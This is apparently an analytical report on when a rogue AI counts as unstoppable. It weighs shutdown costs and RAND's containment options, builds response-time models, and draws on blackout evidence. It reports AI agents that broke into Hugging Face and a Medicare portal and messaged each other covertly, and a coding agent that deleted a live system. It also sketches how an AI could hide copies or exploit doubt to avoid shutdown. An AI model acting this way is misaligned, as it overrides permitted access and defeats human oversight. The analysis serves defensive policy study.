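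A government may refuse to switch off its AI because it fears a rival or because it profits from the AI, and the two kinds of refusal need different responses. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* makes a corresponding distinction for disease. Sometimes each country would act if it were convinced that all the others would, so the task is to reassure them. At other times the last country would gain by refusing even after all the others had acted, so they have to reward it for joining or penalise it for staying out. Similarly, a government that fears its rival would switch off its AI if it could see the rival doing the same at that moment. A government that profits from its AI would gain most by keeping it on then, because its competitors would have just switched theirs off.

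## What price could be paid to stop it?

Governments and companies that want to stop an AI, and have a plan that would work, may still hold back because of what the plan would destroy. Whether the AI then counts as unstoppable depends on how much harm to themselves we assume people will accept.

### Four cost ceilings

People who discuss stopping AI use at least four ceilings, often without stating them:

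- *No ceiling:* a measure counts if it would stop the AI, whatever else it destroys.
- *Survival:* the measure must leave people able to survive and to keep responding to whatever the AI does next.
- *Worth:* the harm that people can expect the measure to prevent must be greater than the harm it does.
- *Tolerance:* people must actually put up with the measure for as long as it has to last.

Suppose people could end the AI only by going without electricity worldwide for a month, which would kill 50 million people. With no ceiling, this AI is stoppable. It is also stoppable under the survival ceiling, because nearly everyone would live and could try something else if the blackout failed. Under the worth ceiling, it is stoppable if it would otherwise kill a billion people, but not if it would kill a million. Under the tolerance ceiling, it is unstoppable if crowds force the engineers to reconnect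 the grid after ten days.

The original reading sets no limit on the harm people could do to themselves in stopping an AI, because Critch and Krueger ask only what people would be able to do. Taken literally, this makes an AI stoppable even if the only plan that works would kill everyone. They can hardly have meant that in a report about human survival, so the most sensible version of the original reading probably requires that humanity survive the plan. This requirement also follows partly from the idea of stopping, because people haven't stopped an AI if a measure cripples them and the AI recovers first.

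The feasibility reading assumes that whoever tries to stop the AI is willing, so it applies the tolerance ceiling only to everyone else. If a government tries to black out its country to stop the AI and its own engineers secretly restore the power, the engineers' refusal counts towards making the AI unstoppable.

Under the graded reading, the reader chooses the limit, and the worth ceiling is one way to do so. The worth and tolerance ceilings will sometimes differ, since people sometimes refuse measures that are worth taking and tolerate others that aren't.

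### Measures one country might take alone

In November 2025 RAND published *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), which assessed three drastic measures: an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools that would fight the rogue AI. Vermeer chose measures that could have global reach and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice. He assumed that the AI had spread around the world, or probably would, and that officials had already concluded it was an imminent and catastrophic threat.

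| Measure | What it would require | What might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | About 150 nuclear detonations to cover a tenth of the world's land | Buildings that shield the AI's computers |
| Halting the internet's routing | Control of nearly all the largest network providers, most of them probably outside the US | An AI that finds routes through smaller networks |
| Shutting down the internet's address directory | Control of the 12 organisations that run its 13 root servers, nine of them based in the US | An AI that uses numerical addresses or stored copies of the directory |
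| Disconnecting the internet physically | Action at more than 1,000 exchange points and on more than 600 undersea cables, counting planned ones | Satellites, private links and connections within countries |
| Counter-AI | A tool able to break into systems and outcompete the rogue AI | A rogue AI that adapts faster, or a tool that escapes control |

A nuclear weapon detonated in space would send out a pulse that induces high voltages in electronics on the ground. But the pulse would be close to full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 detonations. He puts the number for a tenth of the world's land at 150, which implies about 1,500 for all of it. Fewer would do if a weaker pulse caused enough damage, but nobody knows whether it would, and the only real test would be a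 detonation in space.

The pulse might also do more harm to people than to the AI. A metal-clad building without windows cuts the field inside to about a tenth of its strength, and Vermeer suspects that large computing facilities may be well shielded. Power lines are more exposed, but hospitals and waterworks also depend on them. He therefore says the attack would make sense only if it reduced the AI's ability to threaten people more than it reduced people's ability to respond. This applies the survival ceiling to a single weapon. The attack would also look exactly like the start of a nuclear war, so other nuclear powers might retaliate. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all these conditions would hold. If officials knew where the AI was running, he would rather they cut power to those data centres or that region.

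An internet shutdown would kill fewer people directly, but banks, traffic control, public safety and industrial control systems depend on the network. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to help. Disabling the largest exchange points and key groups of cables could still disrupt most traffic and slow the AI's spread. The domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, might be easier to shut down because most of its operators are in the United States and the rest are in allied countries. But a capable AI might manage without it, since it exists for people's convenience. At best, these shutdowns would contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove it without the internet to help them coordinate.

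The third measure would do the least damage to human infrastructure. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves everywhere and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer AI" that would find the rogue AI and delete it. To keep up with an unconstrained opponent, the hunter might need so much independence that people could no longer control it. But its makers could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to gather computing power from scattered devices. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two measures, though nobody has built them.

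He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide. He recommends that governments and companies plan together before a crisis and prioritize preventing one.

These conclusions are evidence about what one powerful government could do in a hurry, and we can learn little from them about whether an AI would be unstoppable on the original reading. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as dividing up networks and cutting power to data centres, and anything that would need lengthy negotiation between countries. He also left out strikes on power stations and computing infrastructure, because he thought they would be hard to carry out on a global scale. If everyone agreed, several of his obstacles would disappear, because no country would retaliate, the network providers and directory operators would cooperate, and the owners of the satellites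 and private links would switch them off. Vermeer thinks it would take thousands of people to disconnect the exchange points, but that would be a tiny share of those available.

### Sorting measures by their cost

Some of the measures Vermeer left out appear in Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, which sorts ways of containing an AI into three classes:

- *Class 0:* measures that affect no more than a single data centre.
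- *Class 1:* wider restrictions, such as closing groups of data centres, breaking up networks or disabling robots.
- *Class 2:* an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power and factories.

Gruetzemacher expects a Class 2 shutdown to affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. He would reserve it for cases where humanity is about to lose power to the AI, and would require extremely strong evidence and approval at the highest political level.

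He also thinks the measures needed to stop an AI would probably escalate abruptly from closing one data centre to much wider restrictions. An AI that people cannot contain in one data centre has probably copied itself widely or is working with other systems, so closing two or three buildings is unlikely to be enough. People may therefore have no intermediate option. Within a week, an AI that the developer could have stopped by losing a day's business might take a national shutdown to stop.

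The first shutdown may also not be enough, because if people lift the restrictions before they have removed the AI, the danger returns almost unchanged. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides pieces of itself on ordinary people's phones and computers, along with a small program that monitors the news for signs that the restrictions are ending and then restarts the AI. The surest protection would be to leave the restrictions in place indefinitely or to replace the network and the computers. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do either unless the damage had already come close to threatening humanity's existence.

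### What societies have borne

Evidence about what people would put up with comes from blackouts, internet shutdowns and pandemic lockdowns. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is among the best documented. It began at 12:33 and cut off electricity across the mainland of both countries, an area where close to 60 million people lived. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E, says it was the most severe in Europe in over 20 years. Most accounts say it lasted around ten hours, but *Blackout in Spain*, a study of the emergency services, says only 55% of Spain's supply had been restored by 22:55. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) says the last supplies returned after about 17 hours, while Spanish system reports say full restoration came at 11:00 the next morning, more than 22 hours after the start.

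Officials reported eight deaths from the blackout, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) used a statistical model trained on daily deaths from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died that week without a blackout. In Spain, 167 more people died than predicted on the day of the blackout and the next two days (95% interval 28 to 300). Of these, 98 were women aged 85 and over. Portugal had no clear increase.

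An earlier estimate was similar but less certain. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with an interval from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more. Over the full week, Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess in either country. They suggest that some very frail people may have died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. A short rise in deaths is also harder to detect over a longer period.

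Estimates of the blackout's economic damage in Spain differ by a factor of four. CaixaBank Research found that household spending fell by 34% on the day, based on payments and cash withdrawals made with the bank's cards. It put the total loss at nearly €400 million, according to The Brussels Times' *Blackout cost Spain €400 million* (2025). Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025) reports the government's preliminary upper limit of €800 million. Powell's *Spain, Portugal count toll from mass blackout* (2025) reports an estimate from Spain's main business lobby of €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of annual output. Spain produces about €4.4 billion a day, so the estimates range from about a tenth to just over a third of one day's output.

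Governments have cut off the internet for longer than that. Egypt's government shut down nearly all access for about five days in early 2011, during the protests against President Hosni Mubarak. The OECD put the direct cost at around $90 million, counting only lost telecommunications and internet services. In Kashmir, India's government cut off the internet in August 2019 and did not restore high-speed mobile service until February 2021. The deaths caused by such shutdowns are hard to count because governments often impose them during violent unrest. These shutdowns also show what a state can force on people, which may be more than those people would have agreed to. A government could use the same force against a rogue AI, but it would need enough police, soldiers and network engineers willing to enforce the shutdown.

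Pandemic lockdowns come closest to a global case. Wuhan, China, was locked down for 76 days in early 2020, and by that April governments had asked or ordered roughly half the world's people to stay at home. World output fell by about 3% that year. Some of that loss would have happened without lockdowns, because frightened people would have avoided shops and workplaces. Researchers still disagree about how many deaths the lockdowns caused or prevented. But billions of people changed their lives for weeks or months to reduce a danger that many had never seen firsthand.

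### Why a short blackout says little about a long one

If we scale the Spanish estimate of 167 deaths by population, a ten-hour worldwide blackout would kill about 27,000 people. If we also scale it by time, a month-long blackout would kill about two million. The real number would almost certainly be much higher, because this scaling is only right if the seven-hundredth hour without power is no worse than the seventh. In the first hours, hospitals run on generators, water tanks are full, and people have food at home. Within days or weeks the fuel, clean water and food run out, often at about the same time.

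Spain and Portugal also had neighbours whose grids were still working, and they could expect help if the emergency lasted. During a worldwide shutdown there would be no unaffected country to send fuel or engineers. The weather was mild that day too, which probably helped. Deaths from accidents more than doubled during the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, and other deaths rose by a quarter. After a typhoon cut off power in Tokyo in 2019, deaths rose by about 11% over three days. Konstantinoudis and Riou warn that their findings come from a single event, and blackouts differ in length, setting and whom they affect.

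People put up with the Iberian blackout partly because they had no choice. Nobody had ordered it, and engineers were doing all they could to end it. If a government had deliberately cut the power and told citizens to expect another four weeks without it, some would have tried to turn it back on.

Lockdowns lasted much longer, but people still had electricity and food in the shops, and many could work and see their families over the internet. A shutdown aimed at AI might remove all of these at once. So people's willingness to stay at home for two months during a lockdown is weak evidence that they would accept two months without electricity or the internet.

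### When a shutdown is worth its cost

To apply the worth ceiling, let C be the cost of a shutdown, q the probability that it works if the threat is real, and L the loss it then prevents. (L stood for a cost limit earlier; here it is a loss.) If the threat is real with probability p, the shutdown is worth its cost on average when:

p × q × L > C, or equivalently p > C/(qL)

Suppose a shutdown would cost 0.1 years of world output, which is about five weeks' worth and roughly three times the fall in output in 2020. Suppose also that the threat, if real, would cost 50 years of output, and that the shutdown has a 30% chance of working. All three numbers are invented. The shutdown would then be worth its cost if the probability that the threat is real were above 0.1/(0.3 × 50), or about 0.7%, so it would be worth it even if people were 99% sure that the threat was not real.

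More expensive measures need much stronger evidence. With the same q and L, a measure that costs five years of output is worth taking only if the threat is at least 33% likely, and one that costs 12 years only if it is at least 80% likely. A measure that costs more than 15 years is never worth taking, even if the threat is certain. Gruetzemacher's demand for extremely strong evidence therefore makes sense for shutting down the world's power, but it would be far too strict for closing a few data centres, which might be worth doing on a faint suspicion. He also argues that leaders will be more willing to authorise a shutdown if they know that the harm will be manageable. If emergency stocks of food and medicine cut the cost of a measure from five years of output to one, the threshold would fall from 33% to about 7%.

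The formula leaves out the possibility that a failed shutdown makes things worse. Suppose that without the shutdown people would still have some other chance, r, of stopping the AI, and that the shutdown would destroy this chance by wrecking their own computers and communications. The shutdown then adds only q − r to their chance of success, and the threshold becomes:

p > C/((q − r)L)

If r is 20%, the threshold rises from 0.7% to 2%. If r is 30% or more, no probability of a threat is high enough to justify the shutdown. Vermeer has this kind of worry about the electromagnetic pulse, because it would destroy equipment that people might need to fight whatever was left of the AI.

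The result also depends on how bad we think the loss would be. Someone who counts all future generations might put the loss from extinction at 5,000 years of output or more, which would make the threshold about one in 15,000. Nobody can reliably distinguish that probability from one in a million. If an alarm at that level came every month and leaders acted on each one, the shutdowns would cost 1.2 years of output every year, more than the world produces. The test is more useful when the threshold is a few percent or higher, because evidence can then realistically show whether a threat is above or below it.

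Economic output is also a poor measure of who suffers. Most of the people who died because of the Iberian blackout were probably long past working age, so their deaths would barely reduce output. A government that considered only output could choose to protect factories over people who need electric medical equipment at home.

### How doubt lowers what people will accept

The same formula gives p × q × L as the highest cost worth paying at a given level of belief. With the numbers above, people who think a threat is 50% likely should be willing to sacrifice up to 7.5 years of world output. The limit would be 1.5 years at 10%, about eight weeks at 1%, and less than six days at 0.1%.

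Officials and the public may estimate the likelihood of a threat very differently. Suppose officials have seen secret evidence and think the threat is 10% likely, while the public has heard only rumours and puts it at 0.5%. The officials would rightly go ahead with a shutdown that costs five weeks of output. The public, reasoning equally well from what it knows, would think that averting the threat was worth less than four weeks of output. The cost of the shutdown would be below the worth ceiling by the officials' estimate but might still exceed the tolerance ceiling. An AI that wanted to prevent the shutdown could rely on ordinary doubt about the threat, without having to convince anyone that it was harmless.

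The doubt would also be hard to remove quickly. After the Iberian blackout, investigators at first considered a cyberattack, which Spain's grid operator ruled out the next day. The 49-member panel that ENTSO-E set up then took ten months to publish its final account of the causes, even though nobody was trying to mislead it. Leaders facing a suspected rogue AI might have to choose within hours, with much less information, while the AI might be forging evidence.

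A shutdown that seems to be working may lose support, because once the attacks end, people may decide that the danger has passed or that officials exaggerated it. Gruetzemacher expects a contained AI to stay hidden, and says that restoring what people had switched off could then be very tempting. If a quiet month led people to lower their estimate from 10% to 1%, the further output they thought worth giving up would fall from 1.5 years' worth to eight weeks' worth. But people should expect a quiet month whether the AI is gone or only waiting, so quiet alone is a poor reason to reconnect. Inspections that find and remove copies would be a better reason.

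### If stopping the AI means ending industrial society

Suppose an AI has spread to so many machines that people can end it only by destroying every computer and giving up the power grid. They do this and the AI stops, but they then have to farm by hand, which cannot feed eight billion, so most people die. It is hard to say whether the survivors have stopped a transformation of the Earth or replaced it with another.

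By the wording of the condition, the survivors have stopped the AI. Critch and Krueger ask whether people could stop "the transformative impact of the technology", and the technology is no longer doing anything because of a collapse the survivors brought about themselves. Critch's remark that humanity could probably give up electricity seems to support this reading, but people who gave up electricity would lose only what it had brought them. The survivors have also lost things that people had long before the AI existed.

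We could instead compare what happens if somebody deploys the AI with what happens if nobody does. People keep their industrial society if nobody deploys the AI, but if somebody does, they either lose that society to the machines or destroy it themselves. On this view, destroying it only changes which disaster the survivors live through, and Critch and Krueger don't count altering the AI's impact as stopping it.

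I would decide between these views by asking whether people could later undo the remedy. Suppose the AI is completely gone, and the survivors have kept enough books and skills to rebuild their power stations and computers within thirty years. They have stopped the transformation, though with terrible losses, so the AI was not prepotent. But suppose copies of the AI survive on hidden disks and would take over any new network. The survivors would then have to live without computers for as long as the disks might work. Although the AI would not be running, its deployment would have caused a loss of industrial society that they could not reverse.

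In that second case, the AI is prepotent only if the lasting change is also large enough to meet the impact condition. A permanent loss of industry would undo much of the industrial revolution but leave most of the world's fields and roads in place, so it might not be large enough. The deaths of several billion people are a reason to think the condition is met, but the definition includes no method for weighing deaths against changes to the land.

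Milder versions are easier to classify. Gruetzemacher mentions restoring power but leaving networks and personal devices disconnected indefinitely, in case the AI is still hiding there. People would have lost the internet permanently and might never know whether this was necessary. That would be a great loss, but much smaller than the change the definition requires, so the AI would not be prepotent.

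## How long would there be to act?

The unstoppability condition refers to "concurrently existing" humans but sets no deadline for them to stop the AI. An AI that nobody can stop this year might be easy to stop in ten years, once somebody has invented a defence. Another might be easy to stop today and impossible to stop next month, once it has spread.

### Unable at what time?

Let S(t) mean that the people alive at time t have the knowledge and equipment to stop or reverse the transformation. Somebody deploys the AI at time t₀, and the damage becomes permanent at time D. We can then fill in the missing period in three ways:

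- *At deployment:* S(t₀) is false.
- *In time:* S(t) is false at every moment from t₀ to D.
- *Ever after:* S(t) is false at every moment from t₀ onwards.

If people can never stop an AI once it's deployed, they can't stop it in time, and if they can't stop it in time, they can't stop it at deployment. The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose a company deploys an AI in 2040, and it starts covering the world's farmland with factories that poison the soil. Nothing works against it until 2050, when engineers invent a tool that disables it everywhere.

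| Reading | If the damage becomes permanent in 2045 | If the damage becomes permanent in 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| At deployment | Unstoppable | Unstoppable |
| In time | Unstoppable | Stoppable |
| Ever after | Stoppable | Stoppable |

Critch and Krueger write that once a prepotent AI is in use, humanity has "no further ability" to stop or reverse its impact. That wording best fits "ever after". But nobody could apply this test in 2040, because the answer depends on what people will invent later. The AI would also count as stoppable under this test even if the tool arrived five years after the soil was ruined.

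An engineer could test an AI against the "at deployment" reading on the day of release, but the reading is too easy to meet. It would count an AI as unstoppable even if people defeated it a week later with a software update.

"In time" is the most useful reading for anyone deciding whether to release an AI, because a defence has to arrive before the harm it is meant to prevent. Being able to stop an AI should also include plans that people could discover in time, which requires some deadline. The drawback is that somebody has to choose which damage sets that deadline. If it is extinction, dated from the last death, "in time" and "ever after" give the same answer, because nobody would be left afterwards to invent a defence.

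### Adding up a response

People can have the right tools and still be too slow. They have to notice that something is wrong, attribute it to a particular AI, agree on what to do, and carry it out. If they do these things one after another, they succeed only if:

noticing + attributing + agreeing + carrying out ≤ response window

For both sides, day 0 is the first chance to notice the danger. Suppose an AI has 100 copies on day 0 and the number doubles every five days, so there are 100 × 2^(t/5) copies after t days. The table uses invented numbers to compare two responses.

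| Stage | Slow response (days) | Fast response (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 21 | 5 |
| Attributing | 10 | 3 |
| Agreeing | 14 | 7 |
| Carrying out | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 51 | 20 |
| Copies by the last day | about 118,000 | 1,600 |

If people have only enough staff to find and delete 10,000 copies, they have about 33 days to act before the AI reaches that number. The fast response finishes 13 days before that deadline, and the slow one finishes 18 days after it.

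The slow responders would still fail if they improved only one stage. If they noticed the AI in five days instead of 21, they would finish on day 35 and face 12,800 copies. If they had agreed on a plan beforehand and needed only one day to confirm it, they would finish on day 38 and face about 19,400. With both improvements, they would finish on day 22 and face only about 2,100.

Saving a day at any stage reduces the final number by the same 13%, so responders should start with whichever stage is easiest to shorten. They can also overlap the stages. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, and a government could begin those before identifying the attacker.

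The example assumes that the AI grows at a constant rate until the last day. In practice, a clean-up would remove copies as it went along, and the AI might run short of computers.

Critch and Krueger imagine that people are "suddenly in unanimous agreement", which reduces the time for agreeing to zero and probably the time for noticing too. The slow responders would then need only 16 days to attribute the problem and carry out the plan. But even on this original reading, the result depends on when we assume the agreement happens. If it happens on day 10, they finish on day 26 and succeed, but if it happens on day 25, they finish on day 41 and fail.

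### How long two real responses took

On 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but didn't identify who had made the system. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led its staff to discover unusual activity by its agents. OpenAI began stopping the test runs that day, linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, and announced the link on 21 July.

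Identifying whose agents were responsible therefore took nine days from the first intrusion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days*, relaying Reuters, says the intrusion ended on 13 July and that OpenAI realised its role only after reading Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI told Reuters that the news agency's reporting contained several inaccuracies but didn't specify them.

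Hugging Face had noticed the attack but couldn't tell whose AI was behind it, and OpenAI, which had the records to work that out, hadn't noticed the attack. A public blog post seems to have connected the two companies.

Later findings suggested the delay was longer. Reuters' sources had dated the first escape attempt to around 9 July. OpenAI's August account dated the first unauthorised internet access to 26 May, 55 days before OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face. An internal team had seen some of this activity in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test.

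In early July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt a server that the agents had been using to leave one another messages. This erased the messages, which the managers in charge didn't know about, and by 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate. OpenAI admits that it could have responded earlier to some of the signs. An organisation has noticed a danger only when the information reaches somebody who understands it and can act on it.

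The other incident took much longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the access |
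|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has documented the access internally | by 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the weakness in the portal | 15 September | 88 |
| The Prime Minister's office learns of it | about 19 September | 92 |

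OpenAI found the access while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, a day before the date in the table. The email then went to the agency's address for public tip-offs, which the agency checks once a day. The government hadn't detected the access either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

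Australia has since decided to make companies report such incidents. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify the government. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare access as soon as it documented it, the agency would have learned of it about 29 days sooner. But a duty to report couldn't have shortened the 54 days before that, because OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the access.

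Better monitoring could shorten the delay before a company reports an incident. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now watches its models in real time during tests. He said this had allowed it to notify the state of New South Wales of another unauthorised access within 48 hours. This is the company's own account of one case, but it suggests that people can cut a delay of weeks to days once they make it a priority.

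None of these systems was close to unstoppable. OpenAI halted the July test runs and quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. In the Medicare case, it found no evidence that the agent had kept any access to the portal. The incidents are therefore evidence of how long organisations take to respond, but they are little guide to how much time there would be to stop a more capable AI.

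The delays might not apply directly to such an AI. One that was multiplying quickly would probably attract more attention than a single visit to a statistics portal. If it did escape notice for 54 days, the 100 copies in the earlier example would become about 178,000. The known delays may also be shorter than typical ones, because we can't measure delays for incidents nobody has discovered yet.

### Could outsiders notice sooner?

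If developers are slow to notice what their systems are doing, other people might spot it first. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) examined whether investigators could use open sources, meaning information anyone can lawfully obtain, to detect an AI outside human control. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and the monitoring of nuclear programmes.

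They recommend three main kinds of evidence. Investigators could collect conversations published by users in which an AI deceives someone or refuses to follow instructions. They could look for unexpected network connections, especially to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, since an agent that relies on one of those models has to contact the company running it each time it reasons about what to do. They could also compare what an AI tells its operators with what it actually does.

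Bollinger and colleagues conclude that such detection is partly feasible and worth building now, but can't work in real time or with high confidence by itself. AI and cloud companies hold much of the best evidence in private records. The researchers warn that the opportunity to detect AI this way may be closing, because an agent that runs entirely on somebody's own computer leaves far fewer traces elsewhere.

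The events of that summer support their caution. They wrote in their paper, dated 23 June 2026, that nobody had yet confirmed a real incident on which to test the methods. The agent had entered the Medicare portal four days earlier, and OpenAI's other agents had first reached the internet four weeks earlier. Hugging Face then discovered the July intrusion through its own monitoring, and OpenAI found the Medicare access in its own records. Outsiders could not have seen that monitoring or those records.

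### A worm that outlasted the clean-up

Carrying out a response can take longer than all the other stages combined. Conficker, a program that copied itself between Windows computers, appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of machines, even though Microsoft had released an update a month earlier that closed the main weakness it used. By February 2009, Microsoft, security researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses had formed a group to fight it. The group took over the addresses that Conficker contacted for instructions, which largely prevented its makers from using it, but nearly a million machines were still infected in 2015.

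The group had needed about three months to notice the worm, understand it and organise. They didn't have to find out who made it, because the clean-up didn't require the makers' cooperation. Identifying the developer mattered much more in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI could switch the agents off.

The clean-up took years because it depended on the owners of the infected machines. Many didn't know about the infection or had little reason to care, particularly once the worm stopped receiving instructions. If every owner had agreed to clean or discard their machine, Conficker would have disappeared quickly, so it was stoppable on the original reading. It also changed little in the world after the group cut it off. People can therefore end most of the harm a program does without eradicating it.

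An AI could be harder to stop than the Conficker worm. Conficker couldn't invent a new way to spread after its makers lost contact with it, whereas a capable AI might change its methods whenever people blocked one. But a worm can run on an old office computer that its owner has forgotten, and today's most capable AI models need much more powerful hardware.

### What researchers know about the fast case

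The example of the doubling copies assumes that an AI can spread by itself. In controlled tests, some AI systems have copied themselves to other machines when given suitable tools and access, but researchers haven't established that one could keep spreading while people tried to remove it.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might lead to loss of control, such as deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They considered whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which is a rating of the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the event. They rated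 autonomous replication only "speculative" because the two available studies gave conflicting results.

The review covers systems available up to the middle of 2025, so it leaves out the models that broke into Hugging Face. Those models showed that AI agents can get into other companies' computers without being told to, which makes the fast case somewhat easier to imagine. They didn't show that an AI could keep running there after its developer shut it down.

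Better evidence may be hard to get. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties. The most convincing way to find out whether an AI can outpace a human response would be to release it and try to stop it.

Uuk and colleagues also warn that after the most severe incidents, people may be unable to detect what happened, attribute it or recover from it. A failure to detect would be especially serious, because people can't start the rest of the response until somebody notices a problem. Uuk and colleagues therefore consider monitoring after release necessary but not sufficient, and people would have to do some of the work beforehand.

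### When the window closes slowly

The time to act can also run out because people come to depend on an AI. They can still act, but doing so becomes more expensive each year. Suppose a country could give up its AI today at a cost of 1% of its annual output, and this cost grows by a quarter every year as people lose skills and businesses dismantle older equipment. The cost would reach about 9% after ten years and 28% after fifteen.

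Speed matters much less with the dependable AI than with the doubling copies. In the earlier example, the slow response took 31 days longer than the fast one and ended with more than 70 times as many copies. A 31-day delay in giving up the dependable AI would raise the cost of doing so by about 2%. The size of the loss people will accept matters much more. If they will accept losing up to 10% of annual output, they have about ten years to act, and if they will accept 30%, they have about fifteen. By contrast, tripling the number of copies that responders could remove in the fast case would give them only eight more days.

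Because a month's delay does so little harm, a government can postpone the decision every month for a decade without ever making an obvious mistake. People may also take a long time to notice how dependent they have become. Bollinger and colleagues found that as agents prove useful, people check their work less carefully, lose track of what the agents have done, and hand over decisions they never meant to give up. So the growing dependence that makes stopping more disruptive also makes people less likely to realise how disruptive it would be. Kokotajlo's "point of no return" could pass in this way without anyone being able to say when.

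This process can happen without an agent escaping or gaining new capabilities. Bollinger and colleagues describe agents that institutions have deployed legitimately and that gradually go beyond their intended role. In their example, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a routine fault to fix in December 2025 and decided to delete and rebuild a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. People noticed because the system had stopped working. If an agent gradually took over a department's purchasing decisions and everything kept running, the only signs might be in budgets and procurement records.

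The October review by Uuk and colleagues doesn't help with this danger because it excludes cases in which people lose control by delegating too much. Slowly losing the chance to act also doesn't necessarily make an AI unstoppable in the original sense, because everyone acting together could still switch off machines that need human upkeep. That would change only if the machines learned to manage without people, or if people forgot so much that none could survive a shutdown.

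### Separate deadlines for stopping and reversing

Since either stopping or reversing the impact would be enough, the window stays open until the later of two deadlines:

T(unstoppable) = max(T(stop), T(reverse))

The deadline for stopping a change can come before or after the deadline for reversing it. Suppose an AI clears the world's forests to make room for its machines. After five years so many species have died out that nobody could restore the forests, and after eight years the AI can defend itself against any attack. In the sixth year people can still stop the clearing, but they can't reverse it. Now suppose another AI covers the world's deserts with solar panels and finishes in three years. After that it is too late to stop the work, but people could still take the panels down over the next century.

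The Hugging Face incident had separate deadlines on a much smaller scale. OpenAI could stop its agents within a day or so of the July alert, and the companies could cancel the passwords and access keys the agents had taken. But some agents had already copied private test data into a public collection. Removing the collection would not remove copies strangers had downloaded, so it may have been too late to reverse the leak by the time anyone at OpenAI knew about it.

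A new invention can move either deadline. Suppose that ten years after the release in the RAND researchers' greenhouse-gas scenario, engineers learned how to remove the gases from the air. If enough people had survived, they could begin to reverse the damage, so it would not have been permanent. The date D in the "in time" reading therefore also depends partly on future technology. A forecaster who uses that reading has to judge which kinds of damage people will never learn to repair, but doesn't have to predict every later invention.

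## Why the threshold moves with governance and defence

Whether people can stop an AI depends on both the AI and the world it enters. A new invention can make the same AI stoppable, and so can anything else that people build, learn or keep in working order before the AI arrives.

### One AI in two worlds

Take again an AI whose copies double every five days, but suppose responders now find and delete a fixed share of the remaining copies each day. If g is the daily growth rate, m the daily removal rate and N₀ the number of copies at the start, the number after t days is:

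N(t) = N₀ × e^((g − m)t), where g = ln 2 ÷ 5, or about 14% a day

The table starts with 1,000 copies and uses invented removal rates.

| World | Removal per day | Net change per day | Copies after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 0% | +14% | about 4.1 million |
| Weak defences | 10% | +4% | about 10,000 |
| Strong defences | 20% | −6% | about 25 |

The AI is the same in every row. It outgrows the weak defences and dies out under the strong ones, because the number of copies rises only if the growth rate g is greater than the removal rate m. The critical growth rate therefore equals m. People can defeat an AI only if its copies take more than 6.9 days to double under weak defences, or more than 3.5 days under strong ones.

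Responders with a limited staff may be able to delete only a fixed number of copies a day. If they can delete 200, they can eliminate the AI only if they start while it has fewer than 200/g copies, or about 1,440.

The AI and the world each affect both rates. An AI that disguises its copies lowers m, and owners who fix the flaws in their computers lower g. For an AI that spreads by copying itself, we can write the condition as:

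AI A is unstoppable in world W ⇔ g(A, W) > m(A, W)

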